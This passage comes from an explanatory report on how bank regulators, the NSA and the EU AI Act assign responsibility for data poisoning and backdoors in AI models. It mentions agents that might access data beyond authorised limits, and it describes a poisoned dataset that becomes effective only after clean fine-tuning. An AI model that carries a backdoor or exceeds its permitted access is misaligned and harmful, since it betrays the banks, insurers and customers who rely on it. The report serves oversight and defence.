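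Parts of the guidance apply to backdoors, although it doesn't discuss attackers. It calls for independent experts who can challenge a model and have enough influence to get it changed. It also says banks should consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data. A second model trained on the same records has this weakness too. The guidance says banks should validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code or data.

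The guidance covers credit scores and similar models but excludes generative AI and agents. The same day, the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. By June, examiners were asking banks whether their AI tools could access or infer data beyond authorised limits, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

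The OCC's November framework addresses generative AI and agents directly. It names data and model poisoning among the threats and points to minimal permissions, rate limits on actions, and ways to shut an agent down. It is meant for examiners and creates no new requirements.

### Dividing responsibility

The data supplier, the model provider and the deploying company can each prevent different problems. The supplier knows how it collected and labelled the data. The provider controls training and can test the model's internals. The deploying company may know little about the data or the training, but only that company decides which files the model can read and which payments the model can approve.

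The NSA guide recommends that data suppliers certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious material when they published it. It recommends that model developers certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer who never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign that certification. Customers learn more by asking, as the guide also suggests, which checks the developer ran and what the results were.

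Under the AI Act, Article 15's duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system. An insurer that develops its own health-pricing model is both provider and deployer. An insurer that buys a finished system is normally only the deployer, with lighter duties such as monitoring the system and keeping its logs. It becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system. Whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original provider planned for it.

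The Act is less clear about data suppliers. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components, but it doesn't list datasets among these. It is also unclear whether a labelling contractor or branch employee with permission to edit the data is an "unauthorised third party". The later part of Article 15 that names data poisoning isn't limited to unauthorised third parties, so it could cover such people.

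For US banks, the OCC framework is clearer about who answers to the regulator. As the National Law Review explains, outsourcing a system doesn't generally shift the bank's accountability for the risks of using it. This remains true when the vendor built its product on another firm's model and the bank has no contract with that firm. The bank can negotiate with its vendor for compensation, audit rights and notice of changes, but it still has to answer to its regulator.

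Even a good contract may not settle who caused a backdoor. As in the bird-name experiment, a poisoned dataset may seem almost harmless until the customer adds clean records. In that case, the supplier provided the poisoned data, but the customer's training made it effective, and none of these texts covers how to divide the loss.

A company that downloads a free model may have no contract. The AI Act's requirement for a written agreement generally exempts free, open-source components, but not general-purpose models. If an anonymous publisher planted the backdoor, the company may have nobody to recover its losses from.
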